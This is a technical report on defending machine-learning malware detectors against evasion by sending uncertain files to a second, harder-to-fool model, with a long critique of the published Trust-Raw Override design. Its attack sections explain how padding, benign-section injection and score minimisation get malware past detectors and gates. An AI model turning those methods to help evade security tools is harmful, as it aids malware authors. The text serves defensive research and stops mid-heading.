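# Sending only uncertain inputs to harder-to-manipulate features: a defence against evasion of machine-learning detectors

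## The problem and the basic design

A machine-learning detector learns from labelled examples to separate malicious inputs, such as infected files or attack traffic, from benign ones. An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that the detector misclassifies it but the input keeps its function. For example, altered ransomware might pass for an ordinary program and still encrypt a disk. Many detectors are vulnerable because they use engineered features, numbers that designers chose to compute from the input, instead of the input itself. An attacker can shift many of those numbers without changing anything the malicious code needs.

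One defence pairs two models. The first needs little compute and scores every input; this model and its features form the main pathway. The second model, the fallback pathway, uses features that take more compute or are harder to manipulate, and it runs only on inputs about which the main pathway is uncertain. The gate is the rule that selects these inputs, and the escalation rate is the share of all inputs it sends to the fallback pathway. If that rate stays low, the system needs little more compute than the first model alone. How hard the system is to evade depends on how the main pathway's uncertainty changes under attack.

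### Engineered features in a Windows program

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that describe the program to the operating system, followed by a section table and the sections it lists, which hold code, constants and other data. Static analysis classifies a program from this file alone. Dynamic analysis runs or emulates the program and classifies it by its behaviour.

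For static analysis, *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published the values of a feature set for 1.1 million files, and much later research has adopted that feature set. Five of its eight groups require software that parses the file. They cover general facts (such as file size), header fields, section properties, imported functions (those the program borrows from system libraries) and exported functions. The other three groups need only the file's bytes. The byte histogram gives the share of the file that each of the 256 possible byte values takes up. The byte-entropy histogram slides a 2,048-byte window along the file and records, on a 16 × 16 grid, which bytes occur in orderly stretches and which in random-looking ones. The string group summarises readable text, including the number of strings, their average length and how many look like web addresses or file paths.

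The number of function names varies from file to file, so the extraction code hashes them into a fixed number of slots, 1,024 for imported functions. Each file becomes a vector of 2,351 numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the vector to 2,568 numbers by adding, among other things, details of code signatures and warnings from the file parser.

The usual model on top of these features is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. Anderson and Roth's untuned version detected more than 98.2% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, on data they called relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues got 94.48% at the same rate on newer files. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed. With these files as the malware,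 the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) dropped from 0.997 to 0.572. Malware was much rarer in that mix, which lowers the measure by itself. But rarity cannot explain the whole drop, because the detector still scored 0.899 on files from malware families absent from training, which were even rarer.

### Padding and section injection

The simplest way to change the features is padding, which appends bytes after the last section. Windows ignores these bytes when it loads the program, so the program runs as before. Section injection adds a new section, filled with content the attacker chooses, and a 40-byte entry for it in the section table. No code in the program refers to the new section, so its content never executes.

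Anderson and Roth's example file has 33,334 bytes, of which 3,818 (11.5%) are zeros. If an attacker appends 33,334 non-zero bytes, the share of zeros falls to 5.7%, although every original byte is still in place. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call such proportions fragile because an attacker can easily dilute content that would be hard to remove from a working program.

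The effect on each EMBER group follows from how the extraction code computes it.

| Feature group | Padding | Section injection |
|---|---|---|
| General file information | file size grows | file size and size in memory grow |
| Headers | no change | recorded header size may grow |
| Sections | no change | new name, size and entropy values |
| Imported functions | no change | no change |
| Exported functions | no change | no change |
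| Byte histogram | shifts | shifts |
| Byte-entropy histogram | shifts | shifts |
| Strings | shift if the new bytes contain text | shift if the new bytes contain text |

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, measured how this affects detection. Their attack, GAMMA, takes content from 75 sections of benign programs and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the mixture that most lowers the detector's score, while penalising the amount added. Before the attack, the EMBER tree model detected about 95% of malware, at a lenient threshold that also flagged 3.9% of benign files. Padding cut detection to 28% and section injection cut it to 14%, with roughly a megabyte of content added per file. Random bytes had only a slight effect, so the drop comes mainly from the added content's resemblance to benign software.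 Demetrio and colleagues attribute the advantage of section injection to the extra features it disturbs.

Replacing engineered features with raw bytes does not remove this weakness. In the same experiment, MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, fell from 69% to 4% under section injection. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 static detectors and found the EMBER tree model the most robust, scoring 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is an average over several attacks and many sizes of change, including files optimised against other detectors, so it does not contradict the 14%.

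Padding is also easier to undo than section injection. Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, strip appended bytes before they compute any features, which removes padding with little computation. An injected section is harder to remove because the file's own table lists it like any other section. Recognising it as useless requires either a deep analysis of the program's control and data flow or running the program.

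### Changing numbers and changing files

Much of the research on evasion studies feature-space attacks, which change the feature vector directly. Let φ(x) be the vector that the extraction code computes from a file x, and let f be the classifier. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f labels φ(x) + δ benign. In a problem-space attack, the attacker must find a transformation T of the file itself such that f labels φ(T(x)) benign and T(x) keeps the file's original function.

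*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference between altering a feature vector and altering a file to the mapping φ from files to features, which has no inverse. A histogram discards the order of the bytes and hashing merges different names, so a desired vector may correspond to many files or to none. An attacker who edits a file to change one feature usually changes others as well, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For instance, injecting a section to change the byte histogram also changes the features that describe sections. They argue that any problem-space attack has to specify the transformations available to the attacker, the behaviour that must survive, how plausible the result looks to a human analyst, and which preprocessing it withstands. Padding, for example, does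 not withstand preprocessing that strips appended bytes. Network intrusion detection has the same gap between features and inputs. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), even the problem-space attacks in that literature lack checks that the altered traffic is still malicious.

A feature-space test can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. It may count an attack as successful when no working file has the altered feature vector. It may also miss real attacks, because such tests often limit the size of the change. That limit comes from image recognition, where an altered picture has to look the same to a person. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and Gimenez and colleagues point out that a malware author loses almost nothing by making the file much larger.

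### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model with all its parameters and can work out which change would lower the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. GAMMA is a black-box attack, and it worked nearly as well when the detector returned only a label instead of a score. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises files against a substitute model and then uses them on the real target. When Demetrio and colleagues tested 200 files prepared against the EMBER model on VirusTotal, the average number of products that detected each file fell from 46.6 to 34.5, out of 70. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same three categories in its taxonomy of evasion attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified,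 taking advantage of that knowledge. Against a gated detector, such an attack targets both pathways and the gate together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a defence must withstand non-adaptive attacks, but that doing so shows very little. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks.

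The standard general-purpose defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked inputs and trains the model on them with their correct labels. The model learns about the kinds of attack the developer thought to include, and for malware the training is slow. The fastest method that the EXE-Bench team found in earlier work took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. By comparison, the EMBER tree model trains in four minutes once the features are ready. A gated defence leaves the fast model unchanged and does extra work at test time, only on doubtful inputs.

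### The design in four steps

For each input x the system does the following.

1. Score. The main pathway computes its features and returns a score, here the estimated probability that x is malicious. From the score comes a label, m(x).
2. Measure uncertainty. The system computes a number u(x) that should be large when the label is unreliable. It may be the closeness of the score to 0.5, or the spread of scores when the model runs several times with small random alterations.
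3. Compare. The gate checks u(x) against a threshold τ.
4. Run the fallback if needed. If u(x) is below τ, the label m(x) stands. Otherwise the fallback pathway computes its own features, and its label g(x) is final.

As a formula, the system's answer is F(x) = m(x) if u(x) < τ, and F(x) = g(x) if u(x) ≥ τ.

Trust-Raw Override, a published design for detecting Windows malware, follows this pattern. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, OBELISK, an open-source system modelled on commercial antivirus products. OBELISK first checks files against known signatures. A tree model on EMBER features then assigns each file a probability p of being malware, in a fraction of a second. The system labels the file benign if p is at most δ and malicious if p is at least 1 − δ. Any other file goes to an emulator and a neural network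 that analyses the record of the program's behaviour, which can take several seconds. In the notation above, the uncertainty is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the gate escalates when it exceeds δ. The paper tests values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.037.

The savings in computation come from the lower cut-off, δ, below which the lightweight model clears a file without emulation. If it had no such cut-off, the system would have to emulate every benign program it met, and most programs on most machines are benign. The OBELISK team acknowledges that attackers can target the same cut-off, because a malicious file that scores below δ never reaches the emulator.

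### When the system is robust

Let y be the correct label of x, and let A(x) be the set of everything an attacker is allowed to turn x into, x itself included. For malware, A(x) should contain every working file that the available transformations can produce, however much larger than the original. The gated system is robust at x if and only if, for every x′ in A(x),

- m(x′) = y whenever u(x′) < τ, and
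- g(x′) = y whenever u(x′) ≥ τ.

A gated system can misclassify an attacked input in two ways. In a confident error, the main pathway is wrong and its uncertainty is below the threshold, so the fallback model never runs. In a fallback error, the gate sends the input to the fallback model, which misclassifies it.

If both pathways classify every input in A(x) correctly, the system is robust at x regardless of the gate, because either branch returns y. The threshold then affects only how often the system uses the harder-to-manipulate features. Otherwise, robustness at x is either impossible or depends on the gate.

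If only the fallback is right everywhere on A(x), the system is robust exactly when every x′ that fools the main pathway has an uncertainty of at least τ. Gating cannot be more robust here than running the fallback on every file, but it is faster. If only the main pathway is right everywhere, the attacker gains by raising the uncertainty until the gate sends the file to the weaker fallback. If the pathways fail on different files, a gate that always picked the right one would make the system robust even though neither model is robust alone. But if a single x′ fools both pathways, no gate or threshold can make the system robust.

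The condition is hard to establish because it must hold for every x′. Testing can reveal a file that breaks the system, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the condition holds. Accuracy and escalation rate on ordinary traffic are even weaker evidence, because the attacker chooses x′ and has no reason to choose a typical one.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. The main pathway scores each file twenty times, with small random changes to the model each time. It labels the file malicious if the average score is 0.5 or more. If the variance of the scores is 0.01 or more, the gate sends the file to the fallback, which classifies it by how the program behaves in an emulator.

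| Version of the file | Average score | Variance | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.97 | 0.001 | does not run | detected |
| After padding | 0.40 | 0.060 | runs | detected |
| After further changes | 0.05 | 0.002 | does not run | passes as benign |

Padding alone is enough to get the file past the main pathway, since a score of 0.40 counts as benign. But the twenty scores vary enough that the gate escalates the file, and the emulator shows the same malicious behaviour as before. The defence is designed for this case. The attacker then injects sections from benign programs until the model treats the file's features as ordinary on every run. The score and its variance both fall, the score to 0.05, and the file goes through. The fallback would still have caught the file, but the system never uses it here, so even a perfect fallback would not change the outcome.

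An attacker who works on a substitute model need only show the real system the finished file, not the padded version. GAMMA needs little alteration for this, because it keeps minimising the score after the label flips. How low the score has to go depends on the gate. OBELISK would still have emulated a file with a score of 0.05, so the attacker would have had to reach a score between 0.037 and 0.0001, depending on δ. If a gate relies on the spread of repeated runs, attackers can also optimise against that uncertainty measure directly.

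### Reject options and cascades

Both parts of the design, the reject option and the cascade, come from work that did not consider attackers. A classifier with a reject option can decline to classify an input. Under the classical rule, which C. K. Chow gave in 1970, if the penalty is 1 for an error and t for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever the most likely class has a probability below 1 − t. A cascade arranges classifiers by how much computation they need and uses the least demanding ones to handle the easy cases. Paul Viola and Michael Jones's face detector of 2001, for example, discarded most of an image after a few quick checks.

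Together they give a cascade in which a rejection sends the input on to the next classifier. *Accuracy-Aware IDK Cascades for Real-Time Object Classification at the Edge* (Ratul, Guo and Yang, 2026) studies a current form, in which each model returns either a class or "I don't know", depending on whether its confidence reaches a threshold. The expected time per input is the sum of each model's running time multiplied by the probability that an input reaches it. With two models this is t₁ + r·t₂, where r is the escalation rate, the fraction of inputs the first model passes on. The paper's fastest image classifier takes 1.8 milliseconds and is right 59.6% of the time; its most accurate takes 45.4 milliseconds and is right 89.6% of the time. If the fast one passed on 30% of images, a rate chosen here for illustration, the average time per image would be about 15.4 milliseconds.

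Ratul and colleagues choose thresholds to minimise expected time while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. A malware gate can use the same decision rule and formula for expected time. The accuracy constraint is harder to transfer because it is an average over images that nobody had tampered with. A cascade can satisfy it and still make a few confident errors, which an attacker can find and reuse.

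## A published example: Trust-Raw Override for Windows malware

In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) describe a gated detector that closely follows the four steps above. A neural network scores every file from its EMBER features, and the detector measures uncertainty by the spread of those scores over repeated runs. On uncertain files, Trust-Raw Override also runs a second model on what the researchers call raw features. A companion mechanism rounds the input features more coarsely as uncertainty grows, and the threshold changes while the system runs.

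The paper's main result is that Trust-Raw Override lowers the attack success rate, the share of attacked malware that the system labels benign, from 72.3% to 34.4%. The defence takes 1.76 times as much computing time as the undefended network. The formulas and tables are detailed enough to recompute, and several of them do not support the paper's conclusions.

### Ten passes and a variance

The main pathway is a network that takes a 2,381-number version of the EMBER vector and has four hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units. It is trained with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the units at each step so that the network cannot come to depend on a few of them. Dropout normally ends with training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same file several times, with different units switched off each time. If the scores vary widely, the label depends on which units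 are active, and the system treats it as unreliable.

Trust-Raw Override makes ten such passes for every file. The uncertainty U(x) is the variance of the scores. (The printed formula averages ten variances, one per pass, which makes sense only as the variance between passes.) The second model runs when U(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi give two uncertainty thresholds, 0.1 and 0.3, but don't say which one is τ.

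Both values are high for a variance. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the passes return 0 and half return 1. Dividing by nine instead of ten, the usual correction for a small sample, raises this maximum to 0.278. No input can therefore exceed a threshold of 0.3 unless the code rescales the variance, sums it over the network's two outputs or uses the standard deviation instead.

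The lower threshold can be reached, but only if the scores vary widely. A variance of 0.1 requires an average score between about 0.11 and 0.89. At an average of 0.5, the passes would have to vary between values such as 0.18 and 0.82. A malicious file whose ten scores average 0.05 has a variance of at most 0.0475, so it is accepted as benign however good the second model is. The paper contains no escalation rate for clean or attacked files, so how often the gate fires in practice is unknown.

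### The raw features

The second model receives 368 numbers in four groups. All four have a counterpart in the vector that the main network already uses.

| Raw feature group | Numbers | Counterpart in the main network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram statistics | 256 | byte histogram, 256 numbers |
| Import and export table hashes | 64 | hashed libraries, imported functions and exported functions, 1,408 numbers |
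| Section header characteristics | 32 | section properties, 255 numbers |
| Entry point and code section properties | 16 | characteristics of the entry section; size of the code |

The counts in the right-hand column come from Anderson and Roth, except the section group's count, which comes from *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025).

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that the raw features "bypass potentially manipulated engineered features". But these raw features are also engineered by this report's definition, and 70% of them are the byte histogram, which padding and section injection both change. Imports and exports are more robust because neither manipulation changes them. However, the second model has 64 slots for their names, compared with 1,408 in the main network, so many more names share a slot. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi had few other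 features to choose from, because EMBER provides feature values and a hash identifying each file, but not the files themselves.

A second model can still help when its inputs overlap with those of the first, because it has learned a different function and a change tuned to the main network may not fool it. This only helps while the attacker ignores the second model. The paper specifies the main network layer by layer but doesn't give the raw model's architecture or separate accuracy, so it is also unclear how well that model performs on its own.

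### Working the mixing formula

In the basic design, the fallback's label is final once the gate fires. Trust-Raw Override instead mixes the two scores:

p_final = (1 − σ(U)) · p_main + σ(U) · p_raw

Here σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The standard one is σ(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U)), which is 0.5 at U = 0. For example, a malicious file might have an uncertainty of 0.15, a main score of 0.05 and a raw score of 0.90.

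1. The weight of the raw score is σ(0.15) = 0.537, which leaves 0.463 for the main score.
2. The main network contributes 0.463 × 0.05 = 0.023.
3. The raw model contributes 0.537 × 0.90 = 0.484.
4. The final score is 0.507, just above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The system barely detects the file, even though the raw model gave it a score of 0.90. With a raw score of 0.85, the result would have been 0.48, and the system would have classified the file as benign. The raw score has to reach 0.89 to outweigh the main network's score here.

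This happens because the variance always lies between 0 and 0.25, so the unscaled sigmoid returns weights between 0.50 and 0.56. When the gate fires, the raw model's weight jumps from zero to slightly more than half and hardly rises after that, so the formula averages the two models rather than letting either override the other.

Averaging also helps the attacker when the main network is right. If that network gives a malicious file 0.90 and the raw model gives it 0.05, the mixture at the same uncertainty is 0.44, and the file passes. An attacker who can fool the raw model therefore has a reason to raise the uncertainty. Averaging also violates the assumption behind the basic design's robustness condition that a correct fallback guarantees a correct answer on an escalated file.

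A scale and an offset would fix the formula. With σ(50 · (U − 0.1)), for instance, the weight at an uncertainty of 0.15 is 0.92 and the final score is 0.84. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi describe σ only as a sigmoid that maps uncertainty to weights, and mention neither. Their code is public, and anyone who wants to reuse the design should check it for a scale and an offset before assuming that the formula works as an override.

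### Coarser features and a moving threshold

The companion mechanism, confidence-adaptive bit-depth reduction, stores features with less precision when the network is less certain. It keeps 8 bits if U is below 0.1, 6 bits from 0.1 up to 0.3, and 4 bits from 0.3 upwards. For b bits the rounding rule is

Q_b(x) = round(x / 2^(8−b)) · 2^(8−b),

which gives the nearest whole number at 8 bits, the nearest multiple of 4 at 6 bits and the nearest multiple of 16 at 4 bits. Small adversarial changes should then disappear in the rounding. According to the paper, changes smaller than 2^(7−b), or 2 at 6 bits, have no effect. That holds only for a value in the middle of its rounding interval. At 6 bits, 5.9 becomes 4 and 6.1 becomes 8, so the rounding can also turn a change of 0.2 into a change of 4.

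The rule assumes features on a scale from 0 to 255, but EMBER's model features are not on that scale. The byte histogram, for example, consists of shares below 1, and even the 8-bit setting would round nearly all of them to zero. The code presumably rescales the features first, but the paper does not specify that scale either. If U really is a plain variance, the 4-bit setting is never used.

The threshold moves by gradient ascent, in small steps of η = 0.01:

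τ_(t+1) = τ_t + η · ∇J(τ_t), with J(τ) = Robustness(τ) − λ · Overhead(τ)

Robustness here means the share of attacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. A deployed detector cannot measure that share because it has no access to the correct labels. What the system uses instead, and how large λ is, remain open questions.

The description of the moving threshold also conflicts with the algorithm. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi write that under attack the system raises its thresholds so that it extracts raw features more often. But in their algorithm the raw model runs when U is greater than τ, so raising τ makes it run on fewer files. They also describe the overhead under attack, 1.5 to 1.8, as a modest increase over 1.76. Nearly all of that range is below 1.76, which would be expected if the raw model ran less often.

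### The reported results

The experiments use 600,000 EMBER files for training and 200,000 for testing, with five runs from different random seeds. The overhead is meant to be the time per prediction divided by the undefended network's time per prediction.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without attack | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 91.4% | 1.00 |
| Bit-depth reduction alone | 44.5% | 90.8% | 1.30 |
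| Override alone | 42.1% | 91.2% | 1.40 |
| Both, fixed thresholds | 38.8% | 90.6% | 1.85 |
| Full system | 34.4% | 91.0% | 1.76 |
| Feature squeezing | 58.2% | 90.9% | 1.30 |
| Mixup | 59.3% | 90.7% | 1.60 |
| Chunk smoothing | 43.3% | 89.3% | 4.00 |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 90.8% | 10.00 |

Feature squeezing reduces the precision of all inputs by a fixed amount, and mixup trains the network on blends of examples. Chunk smoothing classifies pieces of a file separately and combines the results by voting.

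The override alone lowers attack success by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 0.2 points. The full system still detects 93.0% of unaltered malware, the same share as the undefended network. Differences between seeds are about two points, far too small to explain the gain. So the design helps a good deal against attacks that take no account of its gate or its second model. Adaptive rounding also did clearly better than feature squeezing at the same reported overhead, with attack success of 44.5% against 58.2%, which suggests that tying the precision to the uncertainty helps.

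It is less clear that the override's gain comes from the gate. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi did not test the obvious control, which is to run the raw model on every file and average the two scores. That simple ensemble might do just as well, because the mixing weights are close to one half.

They also misread one row of their table. They write that fixed thresholds improve robustness at a higher overhead, but in the table fixed thresholds are worse on both counts, with attack success of 38.8% against 34.4% and an overhead of 1.85 against 1.76.

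The detector also has a high false-positive rate. The paper defines accuracy without attack as the share of benign files that the system classifies correctly, so 91.0% means that it flags 9% of them. Ponte and colleagues set the detectors in their benchmark to a false-positive rate of 1% wherever the model allows it. Reaching that rate here would require a higher score threshold for calling a file malicious. An attacker would then not need to lower the score as far, so attack success would probably exceed 34.4%.

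### Attack by attack

The first six attacks below are white-box. The last two only query the system.

| Attack | Method | Success, no defence | Success, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step along the gradient | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD-20 | twenty smaller steps | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| C&W | searches for the smallest change that flips the label | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| AutoPGD | PGD that sets its own step size | 69.3% | 31.2% |
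| EMBER-PGD | PGD within limits of the PE format | 74.8% | 35.0% |
| BPDA+EOT | gradient attack adapted to rounding and dropout | not reported | 31.5% |
| Square | random search | not reported | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | follows the decision boundary using labels only | not reported | 18.7% |

In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's table, C&W is the most successful attack on the full system, and the defence reduces its success by the smallest proportion, 48.8%, although they call the defence particularly strong against C&W. The average attack success rate of 34.4% also understates the risk from an attacker with several methods, who can use whichever one works on a given file. Such an attacker succeeds on at least 37.2% of files, and on more if the methods succeed on different files.

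The undefended network's results suggest that the attacks stopped early or ran under a tight limit. The network withstood C&W on more than a quarter of files, although that attack has full access to the model and normally no cap on the size of the change. AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD, did slightly worse than PGD. If the attacks were limited in this way, their reported success rates against the defended network are too low as well.

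Of the two query-based attacks, Square needed 2,847 queries on average, with a limit of 5,000, and HopSkipJump needed 1,923, with a limit of 3,000. The paper's argument that so many queries would be expensive and conspicuous is reasonable for an attacker who must probe the real system, but it does not apply to one who prepares files on a substitute for it.

All the attacks on the main list change feature vectors, and a separate test is meant to cover attacks that keep the malware working. It checks the altered files' PE structure, sections, import table and entropy, but it doesn't run them to see whether they still do harm. The headline result, an overall attack success of 24.9%, is also wrong because it counts the files that fail these checks twice. In the combined row, 29.3% of attacks evade detection and the pass rate is given as 92.4%. Multiplying the two gives the 27.0% in the column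 for preserved function, and multiplying by 92.4% again gives 24.9%. The other rows repeat the error. The 92.4% is itself the average of the four pass rates. The share of files that pass every check must be lower, because only 87.3% pass the entropy check.

### Attacks missing from the evaluation

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran C&W with a setting that almost guarantees it will not produce confident errors, which never trigger the gate. The parameter κ controls how far past the decision boundary the attack must push an input, and they set it to zero. The attack then stops as soon as the label flips, while the score is still close to 0.5, where dropout variance can be largest. A higher κ would have produced inputs that the network misclassifies with confidence.

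Only BPDA+EOT takes the defence into account. Rounding has no useful gradient, so BPDA substitutes a smooth function for it when computing the direction of the attack. EOT averages the gradient over the ten random dropout draws. Together they get the attacker past two technical obstacles. But the attack has no term that rewards low uncertainty and no stated treatment of the raw model. (AutoPGD, which the paper also lists as adaptive, adapts its own step size and knows nothing about the defence.)

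The adaptive attack, BPDA+EOT, succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for plain C&W. This suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the plain attack, and a well-built adaptive attack should do at least as well. It was limited to 50 queries and used 38 on average, so it may have had too few steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows how much a stronger attack can change such figures. One Android malware defence kept the success rate of standard gradient attacks below 16.55%, but a stronger attack with no limit on the number of changes succeeded 94.56% of the time.

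A theorem is supposed to fill the gap. Under this theorem, the override detects an attack δ with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−γ²/2) if the attack raises the uncertainty by at least γ times its own length, ‖δ‖₂ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The theorem therefore applies only if attacks raise uncertainty, which an attacker would try to prevent. Attacks on dropout variance do this directly. The bound also doesn't include the threshold τ, although the gate would never fire if τ were high enough.

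Even if the premise holds, the theorem guarantees only a tiny probability of detection. Variance cannot rise by more than 0.25, so γ is at most 0.25/‖δ‖₂. If FGSM changes each of the 2,381 features by 0.3, as in the experiments, the length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, is 14.6 and γ is at most 0.017. The guaranteed probability is then about 0.015%.

### What the gate costs

The ten dropout passes run on every file, because the system needs the uncertainty to decide whether to run the raw model. Gating saves only the raw model's work, which appears to be small. A raw model with the same hidden layers as the main network would need about 1.1 million multiplications for its 368 inputs, compared with 3.1 million for one pass of the main network. The ten dropout passes add at least 6.9 million, even if they share the first layer's computation. On these numbers, dropping the gate and running the raw model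 on every file would take less computation.

The gate could still be worthwhile if the raw features took long to extract. The experiments don't test this, since Chaudhary and Doppalpudi timed everything on features extracted in advance. In a real deployment, the main pathway would already have parsed the file and counted its bytes, so the raw features would add very little work, which would remove the usual reason for a gate.

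The overhead figures do not fit together well either. Both mechanisms rely on the same dropout passes, so the full system should add less than 0.70, the sum of their separate overheads (0.40 and 0.30), but it adds 0.76. The paper's peak throughput of 1.26 million files per second is for inference alone at a batch size of 256. With dropout and uncertainty estimation, at a batch size of 64, throughput is 11,638 files per second.

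The paper ranks the variants by an efficiency score, which is the share of attacks that fail divided by the overhead, then normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

| Variant | Published score | Recomputed, before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Override alone | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Bit-depth reduction alone | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Both, fixed thresholds | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Full system | 0.82 | 0.37 |

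With any normalisation that keeps the order, each mechanism used alone would rank above the full system, yet the published scores put the full system first. A buyer who cares more about preventing successful attacks than about computing time might still prefer the full system, but this formula doesn't support that choice.

The prices contain a larger error. The paper puts the cost of processing a million files at $133 without a defence, $235 with the full system and $1,334 with adversarial training. But $133 is the cost of a GPU for 24 hours at the quoted $5.56 an hour, and the other prices are that amount multiplied by each defence's overhead. The undefended network handles 20,475 files per second, so a million files take 49 seconds and cost about 8 cents. The full system takes 86 seconds and costs 13 cents. At a million files a day, the advertised saving of $401,000 a year over adversarial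 training comes to about $227, even if adversarial training really were ten times slower.

The figure for smoothing's overhead also has a doubtful source. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi put the overhead at 4 to 22 times and cite *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which studies attacks, not smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does report a measured factor of 22, but for randomized smoothing on a CPU. That method classifies twenty altered copies of each file, and the time rose from 0.0132 to 0.2882 seconds. On a GPU, the same defence took only 1.35 times as long as the undefended model. Smoothing by chunks was much faster than randomized smoothing.

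### Adversarial training at its actual cost

Adversarial training is the only defence in the comparison with a lower attack success rate than the full system, 28.6% against 34.4%. The case for Trust-Raw Override therefore rests on the tenfold overhead listed for adversarial training. That figure is almost certainly an increase in training time, wrongly listed as prediction overhead. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its size, so predictions take as long as before. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's review of earlier work gives 8 to 12 times as the increase in training time, and the same range appears in their table of daily running costs. In the latency table, adversarial training takes exactly ten times as long as the undefended network at the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, which suggests that the figures were calculated by multiplication rather than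 measured.

The work they cite for the range does not contain it. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues retrained MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, without changing its architecture. The slow part was making the training examples. One of their attacks had previously averaged 4,424 seconds per file, and at that speed one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. They reduced this to between one and ten days by using fewer attack steps, speeding up the code and running more than 140 processes in parallel. They report no extra time per prediction.

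The same study discusses a defence that would disassemble each program and rewrite its instructions into a standard form before every classification. This would take a lot of computation at run time, and Lucas and colleagues doubt that it is practical.

They also ran stronger tests, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the model altered program files directly. Training a separate model against each attack cut the success rate from 90% to 5% for an attack that moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with harmless instructions, from 26% to 6% for one that swaps instructions for equivalent ones, and from 84% to 30% for one that appends optimised bytes. A single model trained on all three attacks held their success rates to 14%, 13% and 21%, but its detection rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 96.1% to 91.2%. The protection carried over only partly to a collection of other file changes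 that this model had not seen in training. It classified 49% of those attacked files correctly, compared with 23% for the original model.

Training has since come to require less computation. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, also found quick proxy measures for picking the most robust detector from a pool, which takes 20–50% of the usual computation.

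In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's own experiments, attacks succeed less often against adversarial training than against Trust-Raw Override. Adversarial training also adds nothing to the time per prediction, while the full Trust-Raw Override system multiplies it by 1.76. Trust-Raw Override detects slightly more unaltered malware, 93.0% against 91.8%, and avoids the long training. The two methods could be combined by using an adversarially trained network as the main pathway of a gated detector, but the experiments do not test this.

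## Choosing fallback features that are harder to manipulate

Padding changes most of Trust-Raw Override's raw features along with the main network's input, so fooling the second model may take an attacker little extra work. A designer can compare other candidates on three questions:

1. What would it cost an attacker to change each feature while keeping the input's function?
2. Does one change move the features of both pathways?
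3. How accurate is the fallback on ordinary inputs?

How hard a feature is to manipulate usually depends on the direction of the change. For example, anyone can remove Microsoft's signature from a program, but a malware author can hardly get Microsoft to sign one. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) sorted the features of an earlier detector on this basis. They dropped network addresses because an attacker can easily move to another server. They also dropped the names of mutexes, the locks that some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice. They kept imports because adding one is trivial, but removing one means finding another way to get the same functionality.

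If one change to a file affects both pathways, the attacker does not need a separate change for each. A fallback's accuracy on all files probably overstates its accuracy on the files the gate sends it, because those are the ones the main pathway was uncertain about. Many of them will be benign, so the false-positive rate is as important as the detection rate.

### Raw bytes

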